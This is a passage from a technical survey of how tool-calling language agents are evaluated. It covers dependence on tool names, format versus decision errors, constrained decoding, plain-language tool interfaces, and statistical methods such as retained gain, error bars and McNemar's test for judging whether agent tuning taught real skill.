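| Llama 3.1 8B, human | 69.3 | 78.9 | 63.5 | 86.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PA-Tool | 70.4 | 79.9 | 66.0 | 88.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 59.6 | 74.4 | 78.3 | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, human | 65.8 | 76.7 | 78.6 | 82.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PA-Tool | 64.1 | 78.4 | 88.2 | 84.9 |

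PA-Tool improved every score. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the new names matching naming patterns the model absorbed in pretraining. But for Llama 3.1 8B, the human names worked nearly as well, so most of the benefit may come from clearer names. Some of MetaTool's original names are brand names that barely describe the tool. For example, PA-Tool renamed `Figlet`, which converts text into ASCII fonts, to `ascii_converter`. When three people with software experience compared the names, they preferred PA-Tool's in just over half of their judgments and the originals in about a tenth. Clearer names don't as easily explain Qwen2.5-7B's results when no tool was suitable, because human names barely helped there while PA-Tool's added 10 points.

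PA-Tool also raised accuracy at choosing tools on RoTBench from 49.5% to 55.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 66.7% to 75.2% for Ministral-8B. Its effect on complete tasks was smaller. On the retail part of τ-bench, success rose from 6.8% to 9.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 9.7% to 11.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, so bad tool names were evidently not the main reason these models failed at customer service.

### Finding where a failed call began

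A renamed tool can cause errors later in a call. An agent that picks the wrong tool will probably also supply the wrong arguments, and if the scorer recorded only the arguments, researchers would try to fix the wrong problem. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) therefore divides a call into five stages: choosing a tool, understanding its definition, filling in the arguments, handling the result or error message, and completing the task. When a call fails, a program traces the error back to the earliest stage that could explain it.

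The benchmark has four families of perturbation, each at three levels of severity. None of the seven models tested is both open-weight and in the 7B to 14B class. The table gives average success rates for the three smaller models.

| Perturbation | Example | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 98.4% | 96.4% | 92.7% |
| Tool interface | The tool's name becomes an internal code | 85.6% | 88.9% | 95.8% |
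| User's intent | The request contains a distraction | 78.1% | 70.0% | 78.3% |
| Tool output | The result lacks an important field | 50.3% | 42.0% | 31.9% |
| Runtime | The tool times out after a partial result | 70.8% | 64.8% | 61.6% |

Changes to the interface did the least harm on average, but the averages include mild changes, such as replacing a name with another readable one. GPT-5.4 mini had no failures under these mild changes, but its success rate fell to 72.9% under the most severe ones. About 89% of all interface failures began when a model chose the wrong tool.

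Incomplete or misleading results did far more harm than renaming tools, so a study that only renamed tools would miss these models' greatest weakness. Some failures may have been unavoidable. Zheng and colleagues had a person examine 60 results with missing information, and the answer was at least partly recoverable in only 41.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether correcting the stage they had identified would prevent the failures. GPT-5.4 mini completed 21 of 30 tasks with altered interfaces, and all 30 when the prompt gave a readable alias beside each altered name. The altered names had therefore caused the failures. But the aliases restored the clue that the original names had provided, so the perfect score doesn't show that the model could have completed the tasks from descriptions alone.

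### Was the dependence there before tuning?

Qi and colleagues' results for the two general-purpose models show that, at least for tool calls, much of the dependence on names exists before any additional tuning. But developers often train general-purpose models on tool calls after pretraining, so the dependence could come from that stage.

Further tuning can make it worse. Qi and colleagues applied three fine-tuning methods to both models, using only standard tool names. All three reduced errors with those names and increased errors after renaming. The method used to train Gorilla had the largest effect on Llama 3.1 8B:

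| Llama 3.1 8B | Wrong tool, standard names | Wrong tool, after renaming | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this tuning | 22.7% | 50.4% | 27.7 points |
| After this tuning | 13.2% | 58.9% | 45.7 points |

About three-fifths of the final difference between standard and renamed tools existed before tuning. The tuned model also did worse on renamed tools than the original model, so tuning did more than add a skill that worked only with standard names. When Qi and colleagues removed the tool list, the tuned model used its most common tool more consistently than the original model had, which suggests that tuning strengthened existing tool biases.

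Lee and colleagues' results also suggest that ordinary fine-tuning leaves these preferences in place. Training Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 MetaTool examples raised its accuracy at choosing tools on RoTBench from 58.1% to 61.0%. Renaming the tools with PA-Tool raised the tuned model's accuracy to 65.7%, but the untuned model reached 68.6% with PA-Tool's names.

In the household game, by contrast, Gu and colleagues' untuned Qwen3-8B did just as well with renamed actions, and did worse with them only after supervised fine-tuning. Perhaps the model had no strong associations with the game's command names until it was trained on them. Tuning may therefore create a dependence on names in some tasks and strengthen an existing one in others. Lin and colleagues report no test of xLAM-1B-fc's base model with masked names, so we can't attribute xLAM-1B-fc's drop to tuning.

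Models that depend on names can still use definitions well. Qi and colleagues built a program called EscapeGuard that detects when a prompt's tools conflict with a model's habits and increases the weight the model gives to the listed names and descriptions. It cut the rate of wrong choices after renaming to 8.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 7.1% for Qwen3.5-9B without changing either model's parameters. They had trained the detector on examples of such conflicts, and some of the improvement may come from copying the new names more reliably. Even so, both models could usually find the renamed tool once they gave its definition enough weight.

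## Separating a wrong format from a wrong decision

A program that scores tool calls usually judges the decision and the way the model wrote it down together. Suppose a user asks for the greatest common divisor of 12 and 15. A model might write the first of these calls when the scorer expects the second:

```
{"function_name": "math.gcd", "arguments": {"num1": 12, "num2": 15}}
{"name": "math.gcd", "arguments": {"num1": 12, "num2": 15}}
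```

Both contain the right function and arguments, but the scorer in the study by Chen, Chen and Kong rejects the first because its key is "function_name" instead of "name". Larger differences in format can lower scores more. Dream-7B, a model that fills in text in any order rather than from left to right, scored 63.9% on one part of BFCL when it wrote its calls as JSON and 22.4% when it used Python, according to *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026).

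A scorer can also give too much credit. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026), Llama 3.2 1B got full marks on a task that needed a web search and an email when software forced its output into the right structure, although the body of the email was just "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The scorer checked that the email had a body but not what it contained.

### Merging equivalent keys

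Chen, Chen and Kong wanted to know why added instructions raise scores on tool-calling tests. They had GPT-4o write instructions based on successful attempts by the largest Qwen3 model. They added these instructions to the prompts of eight Qwen3 models and tested the models on 300 BFCL requests. They didn't fine-tune any model, so their results don't measure how much of the gain from agent tuning is due to format.

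The first of their four checks, canonicalised scoring, rescores the same outputs after replacing equivalent keys with a single standard one. If $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's call for request $i$, $y_i$ the correct call and $\phi$ the function that replaces the keys, the canonicalised accuracy over $n$ requests is

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{can}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{AST}(\phi(\hat{y}_i), y_i) = 1\right]$$

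where AST is BFCL's comparison of syntax trees. A gain $\Delta_{\text{std}}$ under standard scoring then splits into two parts:

$$\Delta_{\text{std}} = (\Delta_{\text{std}} - \Delta_{\text{can}}) + \Delta_{\text{can}}$$

The part in brackets depends on the names of the keys, and $\Delta_{\text{can}}$ is what survives the merging. The counts for two of the models show how this works:

| Out of 300 requests | 8B, no instructions | 8B, with instructions | 14B, no instructions | 14B, with instructions |
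|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct under standard scoring | 174 | 208 | 193 | 158 |
| Correct except for the key | 29 | 6 | 40 | 72 |
| Correct after merging keys | 203 | 214 | 233 | 230 |

The instructions raised the 8B model's standard score by 34 requests, or 11.3 points. Of these, 23 were calls that had previously failed only because of the key, which leaves a gain of 11 requests, or 3.7 points. The 14B model's standard score fell by 11.7 points, but its merged score fell by only 1.0. The instructions had mostly changed the key it wrote from "name" to "function_name".

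The 4B model's loss shrank only from 16.7 points to 11.0. Most of the remaining loss came from requests for which no tool was suitable. The model correctly declined 57.1% of these without the instructions and only 17.1% with them, which is a change in its decisions.

Counting format errors and decision errors together can even reverse the direction of a result. A short prompt that specified the keys "name" and "arguments" raised the 4B model's standard score by 20.3 points but lowered its canonicalised score by 9.0. Without that prompt, at least 29% of the model's answers must have been correct calls that the scorer rejected because they used a different key.

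The merging has to be narrow. Chen and colleagues merge only keys with the same role, and they don't repair wrong functions, missing names or missing arguments. In *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open*, Santillana (2026) describes a much looser scorer, which gave credit for mentioning a tool. It gave almost the same scores, 0.660 and 0.650, to two Spanish-language security models with 0.66 and 1.1 billion parameters. When Santillana required actual calls on six examples from the models' training data, the smaller model produced them for all six and the larger one for none.

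Some format rules are also part of the task. A tool's description may specify a date format, and the tool may fail if the date is in another format. *Instruction-Following Evaluation in Function Calling for Large Language Models* (Skripko, 2025) tests such rules for argument values, and none of the commercial models in the study followed more than 80% of them. Merging keys rightly doesn't affect these errors.

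### A prompt that gives only the format

A format-only control replaces the full instructions with a short description of the expected format. If it raises the score as much as the full instructions do, their advice about choosing tools isn't needed to explain the gain. The table shows changes in standard scores, in points, and includes a later set of instructions that Chen and colleagues extracted from more balanced examples.

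| Model | Score without instructions | Original instructions | Format only | Re-extracted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.7 | +17.7 | +2.7 | +3.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.0 | +11.3 | +21.3 | −7.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.3 | −11.7 | +15.0 | −9.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.7 | −11.3 | −8.0 | −10.3 |

The format description worked much better than the full instructions for the 8B and 14B models. A single sentence telling the models to use the key "function" instead of "name" lowered the 8B model's score by 39.7 points and the 14B model's by 48.3.

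The format-only gain for the 8B model was still 11.7 points after merging keys, so merging alone misses part of the effect of format. In one example, the untreated model gave the right values for a compound-interest calculation but left out the function's name. Merging can't restore a missing name, but the format description prompted the model to include it. When the prompt lists only one function, leaving out its name is hardly a wrong decision, because there are no other tools to choose from. Of the 34 requests that the 8B model gained with the full instructions, 28 came from BFCL's single-function category.

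The 1.7B model, by contrast, seems to have benefited from the advice itself. Merging keys left its whole gain of 17.7 points intact. The format description alone raised its score by only 2.7 points, while a version of the instructions without any JSON cues raised it by 16.7. That version also raised the 8B model's score by 10.3 points, so the success of the format-only prompt doesn't prove that the rest of the instructions was useless.

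### Instructions from balanced examples

GPT-4o wrote the original instructions from high-scoring attempts only. Some of these attempts scored well partly because they used the key the scorer expected, and the instructions repeated that key. Chen and colleagues therefore had Qwen3-32B write new instructions from a balanced mix of high- and low-scoring attempts. With these instructions, the 8B model's gain became a loss, and the 1.7B model's gain nearly vanished.

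Because both the model writing the instructions and the examples had changed, the researchers also tested the other combinations. Whichever model wrote them, instructions based on high-scoring examples raised the 8B model's score by about 11 points, while those based on balanced examples lowered it. The choice of examples therefore mattered more than which model wrote the instructions.

This check is harder to interpret than the first two. The re-extracted instructions don't mention the expected keys, so for the 8B model the check partly repeats the format test. The original gains may also be partly due to luck. When GPT-4o wrote instructions from three new sets of high-scoring examples, the 8B model gained only 3.2 points on average and the 1.7B model lost 6.3. The 1.7B model's original gain evidently wasn't a reliable effect of learning from successful attempts, even though it had passed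 both earlier checks.

### Other models and benchmarks

The last check is whether a gain appears with other models and on other tests. Chen and colleagues gave the same instructions to five Llama and Gemma models, and the format-only prompt did better than the full instructions with all five. Llama 3.1 8B gained 17.3 points from the format description and 16.7 from the full instructions, while Llama 3.1 70B gained 65.0 and 1.0. When the scorer accepted equivalent keys, the 65.0-point gain fell to 5.7, so the 70B model had been making mostly good calls in a format that the scorer rejected.

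API-Bank requires calls in square brackets instead of JSON. A prompt that asked for BFCL's JSON format cut the models' average score on API-Bank from 50.2% to 7.5%. When the researchers used a program to convert the same outputs to API-Bank's syntax, the score returned to 51.0%, so the models' decisions had hardly changed.

However, format can't explain every gain on API-Bank. Instructions extracted from successful attempts raised Qwen3-8B from 51.3% to 70.3%, while a description of the format raised it only to 52.9%. Generic advice did about as well as the extracted instructions, so the instructions probably improved the model's decisions without conveying much specific to the successful attempts.

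### Applying the checks to a fine-tuned model

The corresponding comparison for agent tuning is between the tuned model and the model it started from.

| Check | What the experimenter does | Result if the gain is mostly format |
|---|---|---|
| Merging keys | Rescores saved outputs of both models with the same list of equivalent keys | The tuned model's lead shrinks |
| Format only | Gives the original model a description of the format, or tunes a copy of it on the format alone | The original model or the copy nearly catches up |
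| Balanced examples | Retrains on records selected without regard to the benchmark's format | The lead disappears |
| Transfer | Tests both models on another benchmark, and converts their calls to its format | The lead doesn't carry over, even after conversion |

For example, suppose the original model scores 40%, the original model with a format description 60%, and the tuned model 75%. Format can then explain 20 of the 35 points gained. The other 15 could come from better decisions or from format that the original model failed to pick up from its prompt. Tuning a copy of the original model on format alone would help distinguish these explanations. Its training requests could state the tool and arguments, as in "Call `get_rate` with the currency USD", so that the copy would practise writing calls without having to work out either.

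Santillana's larger model shows that fine-tuning can teach format much more thoroughly than judgment. After a long phase of training on tool calls, the model still gave the marker that opens a call a probability of at most about 1 in 10,000. A short second round of fine-tuning raised its rate of well-formed calls on its training examples from 10.0% to 95.9%, but it passed only 53.6% of tests on requests about new items. It also called tools too readily. When a prompt mentioned a security flaw or a shell command but needed no call, the model answered without one only 17% of the time.

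*Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning reward designed to make small models master JSON before they focus on choosing tools and arguments. Testing checkpoints from throughout training would show whether the model's decisions kept improving after its format errors had gone.

The experimenter must first check that the scoring program can parse both models' calls. BFCL can either put tool descriptions in the prompt as text or use a model's native call format, which requires a suitable parser. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports that its researchers couldn't determine which format the Velvet models use, although these models had reportedly been trained for tool calls. If the parser is wrong, a low score can't be used to judge a model's decisions.

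A scorer can also check whether a wrong answer would have been right under the rules used in training, which is one way to compare imitation with reinforcement learning.

### Constrained decoding as a control

Constrained decoding prevents a model from writing anything outside a permitted format. At each step, the software removes the tokens that would break the format and rescales the probabilities of the rest:

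$$p_c(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \cdot \mathbb{1}[x_t \text{ is allowed}]$$

Here $x_t$ is the next token and $x_{<t}$ is all the text before it, including the prompt. Using the method on both the original and the tuned model removes format errors from the comparison. If the tuned model led only because it wrote valid calls, its lead should mostly disappear.

Restricting an untuned model to the names of the available tools can greatly improve its accuracy at choosing tools. In the PA-Tool study, Lee and colleagues found that this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on RoTBench from 49.5% to 78.1%, above the 70.5% that the tuned model ToolLLaMA scored without the restriction. The method doesn't help models that already write valid calls. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that it changed the BFCL accuracy of such Llama and Mistral models by 0.0 points.

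Errors that remain under the constraint are better evidence of wrong decisions. In *Brief Is Better* (2026), models limited to valid function names and given no room for reasoning first still chose the wrong function in 24.5% of cases for the 1.5B model and 9.5% for the 7B model. Chavan found that, with or without the constraint, Qwen3-0.6B left out the email in the task that needed both a search and an email.

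But constrained decoding can also change decisions, especially the decision to call no tool. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) tested Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 4B on requests with and without a suitable tool. Although "None" was always a permitted answer, constrained decoding lowered the 0.6B model's accuracy at declining English requests by 29.5 points compared with free generation, while raising its accuracy at choosing tools by 17.0 points. Testing only requests that needed a tool would not have revealed the drop.

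Lee also separated the two effects of a constraint, which determines both what a model may write and when it stops. For the 4B model in English, the full constraint improved tool choice by 59.6 points, but stopping the model after its first line accounted for 53.7 of them. Stopping early probably helped because the scorer rejected answers that mentioned more than one tool, as long explanations often do.

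The constraint may also lead the model to decisions it had not already made. Compared with stopping after one line, it turned 698 wrong answers into correct refusals. Of these, 545 had contained no readable answer, and none was a correct refusal that the scorer had rejected. Rescoring saved outputs avoids this problem because the model generates nothing new.

A badly designed constraint can stop tool calls altogether. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) traces one such failure to software that enforced a JSON format for the final answer and so blocked the tokens that begin a tool call. The models appeared to be choosing not to use tools because the software prevented them from calling any.

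### Tool calls in plain language

Having to write in a format may make the decision itself worse, though all these methods treat the format as something added to a decision. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured this effect on problems in mathematics, science and logic. Qwen3-8B lost 6.6 points on average when the prompt asked for a format such as JSON, and 8.7 when the software also enforced it. Across the open-weight models, letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer recovered most of the loss. The same could happen when a model has to choose a tool, though these weren't tool-calling tasks.

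Johnson, Pain and West (2025), in *Natural Language Tools*, removed structured calls. Their prompt describes each tool in ordinary language and asks the model to think briefly, then write the name of every tool followed by YES or NO. A simple program reads the list and runs the chosen tools, and a separate step writes the reply to the user. Across ten models and 6,400 trials, accuracy rose from 69.1% with structured calls to 87.5%. None of the ten models was in the 7B to 14B class.

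Somma, Plante and Premji (2026), in *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools*, repeated the experiment with 14 models, including some small ones. They used the same two settings, customer service for a music venue and mental-health support, with 16 messages each. An answer counted as correct only if it selected exactly the right tools. Average accuracy rose from 47.4% to 62.3%. The table gives the results for the three smallest open-weight models.

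| Model | Structured calls | Plain language | Failed structured trials, out of 320 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.0% | 39.4% | 320 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.9% | 47.8% | 37 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 39.3% | 42.7% | 34 |

Mistral 7B has no built-in support for tool calls, so its score of zero reflects the interface. When it could answer in words, it picked exactly the right tools in almost two-fifths of cases. Somma and colleagues calculated Llama's accuracy only over trials without errors, so calls that failed outright can't explain the 14.9-point gap. The interface must have affected which tools Llama selected.

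JSON may not be the cause, though, because the plain-language prompt also makes the model consider every tool and gives it room to reason, and either could improve its choices. Also, 14 of the 32 messages needed several tools at once, and Johnson and colleagues found that structured calls failed more often on such messages.

The size of the benefit also depends heavily on the set-up. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 85% with structured calls in the original study and 18.8% in the replication. Mistral 7B and a large Qwen model produced 627 of the replication's 755 structured errors. Neither study tested whether models filled in a tool's parameters correctly.

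Taheri, Naaman and colleagues (2026) did include parameters in *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling*. They gave the tool definitions as ordinary instructions and had the model write its call as a normal reply. On BFCL's user-contributed requests, Qwen3-8B scored 83.3% this way and 75.5% with its native call format. Qwen3-1.7B scored slightly lower with the ordinary instructions (72.8% against 74.6%). Phi-4 Mini (3.8B) rose from 30.0% to 44.3%, but a more conventional prompt raised it to 62.5%, so the best prompt may differ between small models.

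These were general-purpose models, but the comparison would also be useful for agent-tuned ones. If a tuned model beat its original version with structured calls but not when both answered YES or NO for each tool, the tuning would mostly have taught it to write calls. The reverse inference is less reliable, because tuning may have damaged the model's ability to answer in formats not used in tuning.

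## From scores to a verdict

Before running any of these tests, an experimenter should decide which results would count against the claim. Otherwise, they can make almost any scores fit either explanation.

### A procedure

1. Fix the claim. "This model has general agent skill" is too vague to test. "This model keeps at least 80% of its advantage when the commands are reworded" can fail.
2. Choose a reference model to compare with the tuned one.
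3. Write several variants of each kind of change, and check that they preserve the information in the original.
4. Run both models on the same tasks under every variant, several times, with the same settings.
5. Compare the results task by task.
6. Report the mean, the spread and the worst case.
7. Repeat the test on several checkpoints, the copies of the model saved during training.

The right baseline depends on the claim. Comparing the tuned model with the checkpoint it started from shows the effect of the tuning as a whole. A claim about the agent records in particular requires comparing the tuned model with a copy trained on everything except those records. In Zeng and colleagues' study, the 13B model's apparent gain on held-out tasks disappeared in the second comparison.

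The variants and repetitions can follow *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), in which Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran every task five times, wrote five paraphrases of each instruction and separately changed the format of the tools. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds a useful check. A second language model confirmed that each edit changed only one part of the task, kept its goal and left it solvable, and edits that failed were rewritten.

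The claim should also specify whether the model must pass on average or under every wording. *MemToC* (2026), a study of conflicts between a model's memory and its tools, used three wordings. Only one fine-tuned model met the study's criterion under all three. Another failed it on the pooled results but passed under one wording.

Several checkpoints are needed because the published one is often the one with the luckiest score. Fu and colleagues trained AgentRefine for ten passes over the data and reported the checkpoint with the best average results. If ten checkpoints were equally good and their scores differed only by independent random errors, the best score would on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high. Selecting a checkpoint on separate tasks is safer. Testing the other checkpoints also shows whether dependence on the prompt grows as training continues.

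### Retained gain

Retained gain is the share of a tuned model's advantage over the reference that remains after a perturbation. If $T$ is the tuned model's score and $R$ the reference model's, then

$$\text{retained gain} = \frac{T_{\text{perturbed}} - R_{\text{perturbed}}}{T_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}}}$$

A value of 100% means that the tuned model kept its whole advantage over the reference under the new prompt, and 0% means that it did no better than the reference. Subtracting the reference's score under the new prompt allows for the possibility that the new prompt is harder.

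For example, *AgentRefine* reports ALFWorld success rates of 67.2% for Agent-FLAN and 22.4% for the reference model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When "with" became "using", the scores were 21.6% and 23.1%. Agent-FLAN's lead went from 44.8 points to −1.5, so its retained gain is −1.5 / 44.8, or −3%. The table gives each model's lead over the reference in percentage points, with the retained gain in brackets.

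| Prompt | AgentGym | Agent-FLAN | AgentRefine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.5 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| "with" becomes "using" | 6.0 (15%) | −1.5 (−3%) | 26.9 (120%) |
| "go to" becomes "move to" | 24.6 (62%) | 26.8 (60%) | 26.9 (120%) |
| "take" command reordered | 14.9 (38%) | 9.7 (22%) | 36.6 (163%) |
| No space before item numbers | 20.9 (53%) | 34.3 (77%) | 27.6 (123%) |
| Mean of the four changes | 16.6 (42%) | 17.3 (39%) | 29.5 (132%) |
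| Spread of the lead | 33.5 | 46.3 | 14.2 |

The last row uses the measure of spread from *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, which is the largest lead under any wording minus the smallest. Agent-FLAN kept three-quarters of its lead under one change and none under another, so its mean hides a lot of variation.

The table leaves out the results of retraining without ALFWorld data. Including them would lower the means to 25% for AgentGym, 22% for Agent-FLAN and 125% for AgentRefine. The paper's averages can't be used to calculate retained gain because they include both the retraining results and the original scores.

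The Instruct version of Llama 3 is not an ideal reference here, because Fu and colleagues started from the base version, which Meta trained further to make Instruct. The leads therefore compare two ways of training the same base model and don't measure what agent tuning added. If the base model scored zero under every prompt, AgentGym would retain 61% of its gain, Agent-FLAN 57% and AgentRefine 112%. The loss for the first two would be smaller but still large.

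Assuming a reference of zero is the same as dividing the perturbed score by the original one. Rabanser and colleagues use this ratio, capped at 1, to measure robustness, and Xu and colleagues report the percentage lost. Such measures are useful to a buyer who wants a dependable agent. Two of the models in *AgentPerturb* scored 64% on the same unaltered tasks, but one lost 15.5% of its score after perturbation and the other lost 43.1%. The ratio is less useful for judging what a model learned from tuning. After the change to "using", Agent-FLAN kept 32% of its score but no longer beat the reference, which had no agent tuning.

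Retained gain becomes meaningless when the original gain is small. Fu and colleagues also trained a version of AgentRefine on data that had not been checked for errors. It scored 25.4% on the original prompt, four games more than the reference, and averaged 25.7% over the four rewordings. Its retained gain is 162%, higher than the finished model's, although it is a far worse agent. If it had solved five fewer games on the original prompt, its retained gain would have been below −600%. Reports should therefore always give the ratio together with the model's leads over the reference, in percentage points, on the original prompt and on the rewordings.

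When gains are larger, the measure can show patterns that are hard to see in separate scores. A version of AgentRefine trained on 8,000 records retained 106% of its gain under rewording, and a version trained without corrected mistakes retained 103%. Learning from corrections therefore doesn't seem to explain AgentRefine's stability. A version trained on half as many records retained only 62%, which supports Fu and colleagues' view that the amount of data mattered most.

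A perturbation can also make the task easier, which can lower the retained gain even when the tuned model has lost no skill. If a clearer prompt raised the reference score from 22% to 70%, even a tuned model that scored 100% would lead by only 30 points.

### How much could be chance

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, list 134 tasks for ALFWorld, 112 for BabyAI, 90 for ScienceWorld, 60 for PDDL and 20 for Jericho. These are small samples. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error of a success rate $p$ on $n$ tasks, and for the difference between two independent rates:

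$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad \text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}$$

Agent-FLAN's score fell from 67.2% to 21.6%, a drop of 45.6 points. The two scores have standard errors of 4.1 and 3.6 points, which give the difference a standard error of 5.4. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 11 points, either side of the drop, so chance can't explain it.

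AgentRefine's retained gain is much less certain. Its original lead of 22.4 points also has a margin of error of 11 points. Even if the lead under the new wordings were exactly 29.5 points, the retained gain could be anywhere from 88% to 259%. Rewording probably did AgentRefine little harm, but the data don't show that it helped.

On Jericho, AgentRefine succeeded in two of 20 games (10%) and Agent-FLAN in none, a difference that shows nothing by itself. The usual formula for margins of error also fails here, because it gives 0% no margin and 10% an interval that starts at −3%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found the same faults in error bars for a 20-question test of tool use. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100%. The Wilson intervals for the two Jericho scores are 3% to 30% and 0% to 16%, so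 they overlap widely.

Agents also vary from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, even at temperature 0, where the model should always choose the most probable token. In one case, two runs began with the same 93 tokens and then diverged slightly, and only one solved the task.

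The scores in the worked example's table come from single runs that always took the most probable token. Fu and colleagues also ran each model ten times at temperature 1, with the original prompt only. AgentRefine averaged 60.1% and Agent-FLAN 54.7% across those runs, but in the single runs Agent-FLAN led 67.2% to 44.8%. AgentRefine's average is higher than all four of its scores under rewording, so its retained gain of 132% may be due in large part to an unusually low original score. All four scores in the formula need to come from the same settings, preferably those the agent will use in practice.

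Before running a test, an experimenter can work out the smallest difference it is likely to detect. Miller gives a formula for two models that attempt the same $n$ tasks $K$ times each:

$$\delta = (z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K + \sigma_B^2/K}{n}}$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance across tasks of the difference between the models' true success rates, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much each model varies between attempts at the same task. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level, the bracket equals 2.8. Miller's illustrative values are 1/9 for $\omega^2$ and 1/6 for each of the others. With these, the smallest detectable differences are:

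| | 1 run per task | 5 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 134 tasks | 16 points | 10 points | 9 points |
| 20 tasks | 42 points | 26 points | 24 points |

Repeating a test soon stops helping, because more runs average out the model's randomness but not the luck of which tasks are in the test. Over ten runs of Jericho, AgentRefine averaged 11.0% and Agent-FLAN 0.0%. This is fair evidence that AgentRefine is better at Jericho's 20 games, but 20 games are a small sample of text adventures.

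Rewording 134 tasks to make four versions of each doesn't give 536 independent tasks either, since a hard task is usually hard in every version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with this by resampling whole questions together with all their paraphrases. The same method gives an interval for retained gain. A program draws 134 tasks at random with replacement, takes every result for each task drawn, and recalculates the retained gain. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the values form the interval.

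### Comparing outcomes in pairs

The formula for independent rates ignores the fact that both prompts use the same games. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses this fact by looking only at the tasks whose outcome changed. Let $b$ be the number solved only under the original prompt and $c$ the number solved only under the new one. If the wording made no difference, a changed task would be equally likely to fall in either group. The test statistic is

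$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b - c| - 1)^2}{b + c}$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With fewer than 25 changed tasks, the software that Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, describes calculates the exact probability instead, as for tosses of a fair coin.

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates the test with 20 problems. A new method solves eight that the old one failed and fails one that the old one solved. The test excludes the 11 problems on which the methods agree. If the methods were equally good, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 0.039, so the improvement is statistically significant.

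Agent-FLAN solved 90 of the 134 ALFWorld games with the original commands and 29 after "with" became "using". Even without results for each game, at most 119 outcomes can have changed, so the statistic is at least 30 and the drop is significant whichever games changed. AgentRefine's rise from 60 games to 67 is harder to judge. If it gained eight games and lost one, the probability is again 0.039, but if it gained nine and lost two, it is 0.065. Publishing the outcome of every game would settle such questions with no extra work. For the two Jericho games, the probability is 0.5.

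McNemar's test shows whether the tuned model's results changed, but not whether they changed more than the reference's. For that, the experimenter can calculate for each task

$$d_i = (T_i - R_i)_{\text{original}} - (T_i - R_i)_{\text{perturbed}}$$

and find the mean of $d_i$ and its standard error, which is the standard deviation of $d_i$ divided by $\sqrt{n}$. If the 95% interval lies above zero, the advantage from tuning has shrunk.

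Testing many variants produces some false alarms. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether agents respect permissions, involves 270 McNemar tests. Even if none of the changes had any effect, we would expect about 13 tests to fall below the 5% level. Holm's correction guards against this by comparing the smallest of $m$ p-values with 0.05/$m$, the next with 0.05/($m$ − 1), and so on until one exceeds its threshold. Chandrahas applied it to nine models' published scores on a test with 14,042 questions and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant. The worst-case wording especially needs such a correction, because the experimenter picks it for its low score.

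A non-significant result doesn't show that the skill survived, because a test with 20 tasks would rarely detect a loss. To show that it did, the experimenter should decide in advance what share of the gain must be retained, such as 80%, and require the whole interval to lie above that threshold. At 80%, a gain of 45 points permits a loss of 9 points, about the smallest difference that ten runs on 134 tasks can detect. Small gains are very hard to confirm as skill, because a gain of 10 points permits a loss of only 2 points, which would require ten runs on about 2,800 tasks by Miller's formula.

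### The verdict

The table assumes a clear gain under the training prompt that remains after canonicalised scoring, so a difference in keys alone can't decide the verdict. "Kept" means the whole interval for retained gain is above 80%, and "mostly lost" means the whole interval is below 50%. These limits are arbitrary, but fixing them in advance prevents an experimenter from adjusting them to fit the result.

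| Verdict | Template reworded | Tools or objects renamed | Familiar tool redefined | Check before accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template learned | Mostly lost | Any result | Any result | The new wording carries the same information |
| Names learned | Kept | Mostly lost | Often keeps its old use | The descriptions contain what the names conveyed |
| Skill learned | Kept | Kept | Follows the new definition | The gain also appears on held-out tasks |
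| Undecided | Any other pattern | Any other pattern | Any other pattern | More tasks, runs or variants might settle it |

GiGPO-7B, the household agent that Kim and colleagues tested with reworded goals, is a fairly clear case of an agent that learned specific object names. It kept its full lead over untuned Qwen2.5-7B when the goal added a word to an object's name, but only 12% of that lead when the goal used a synonym.

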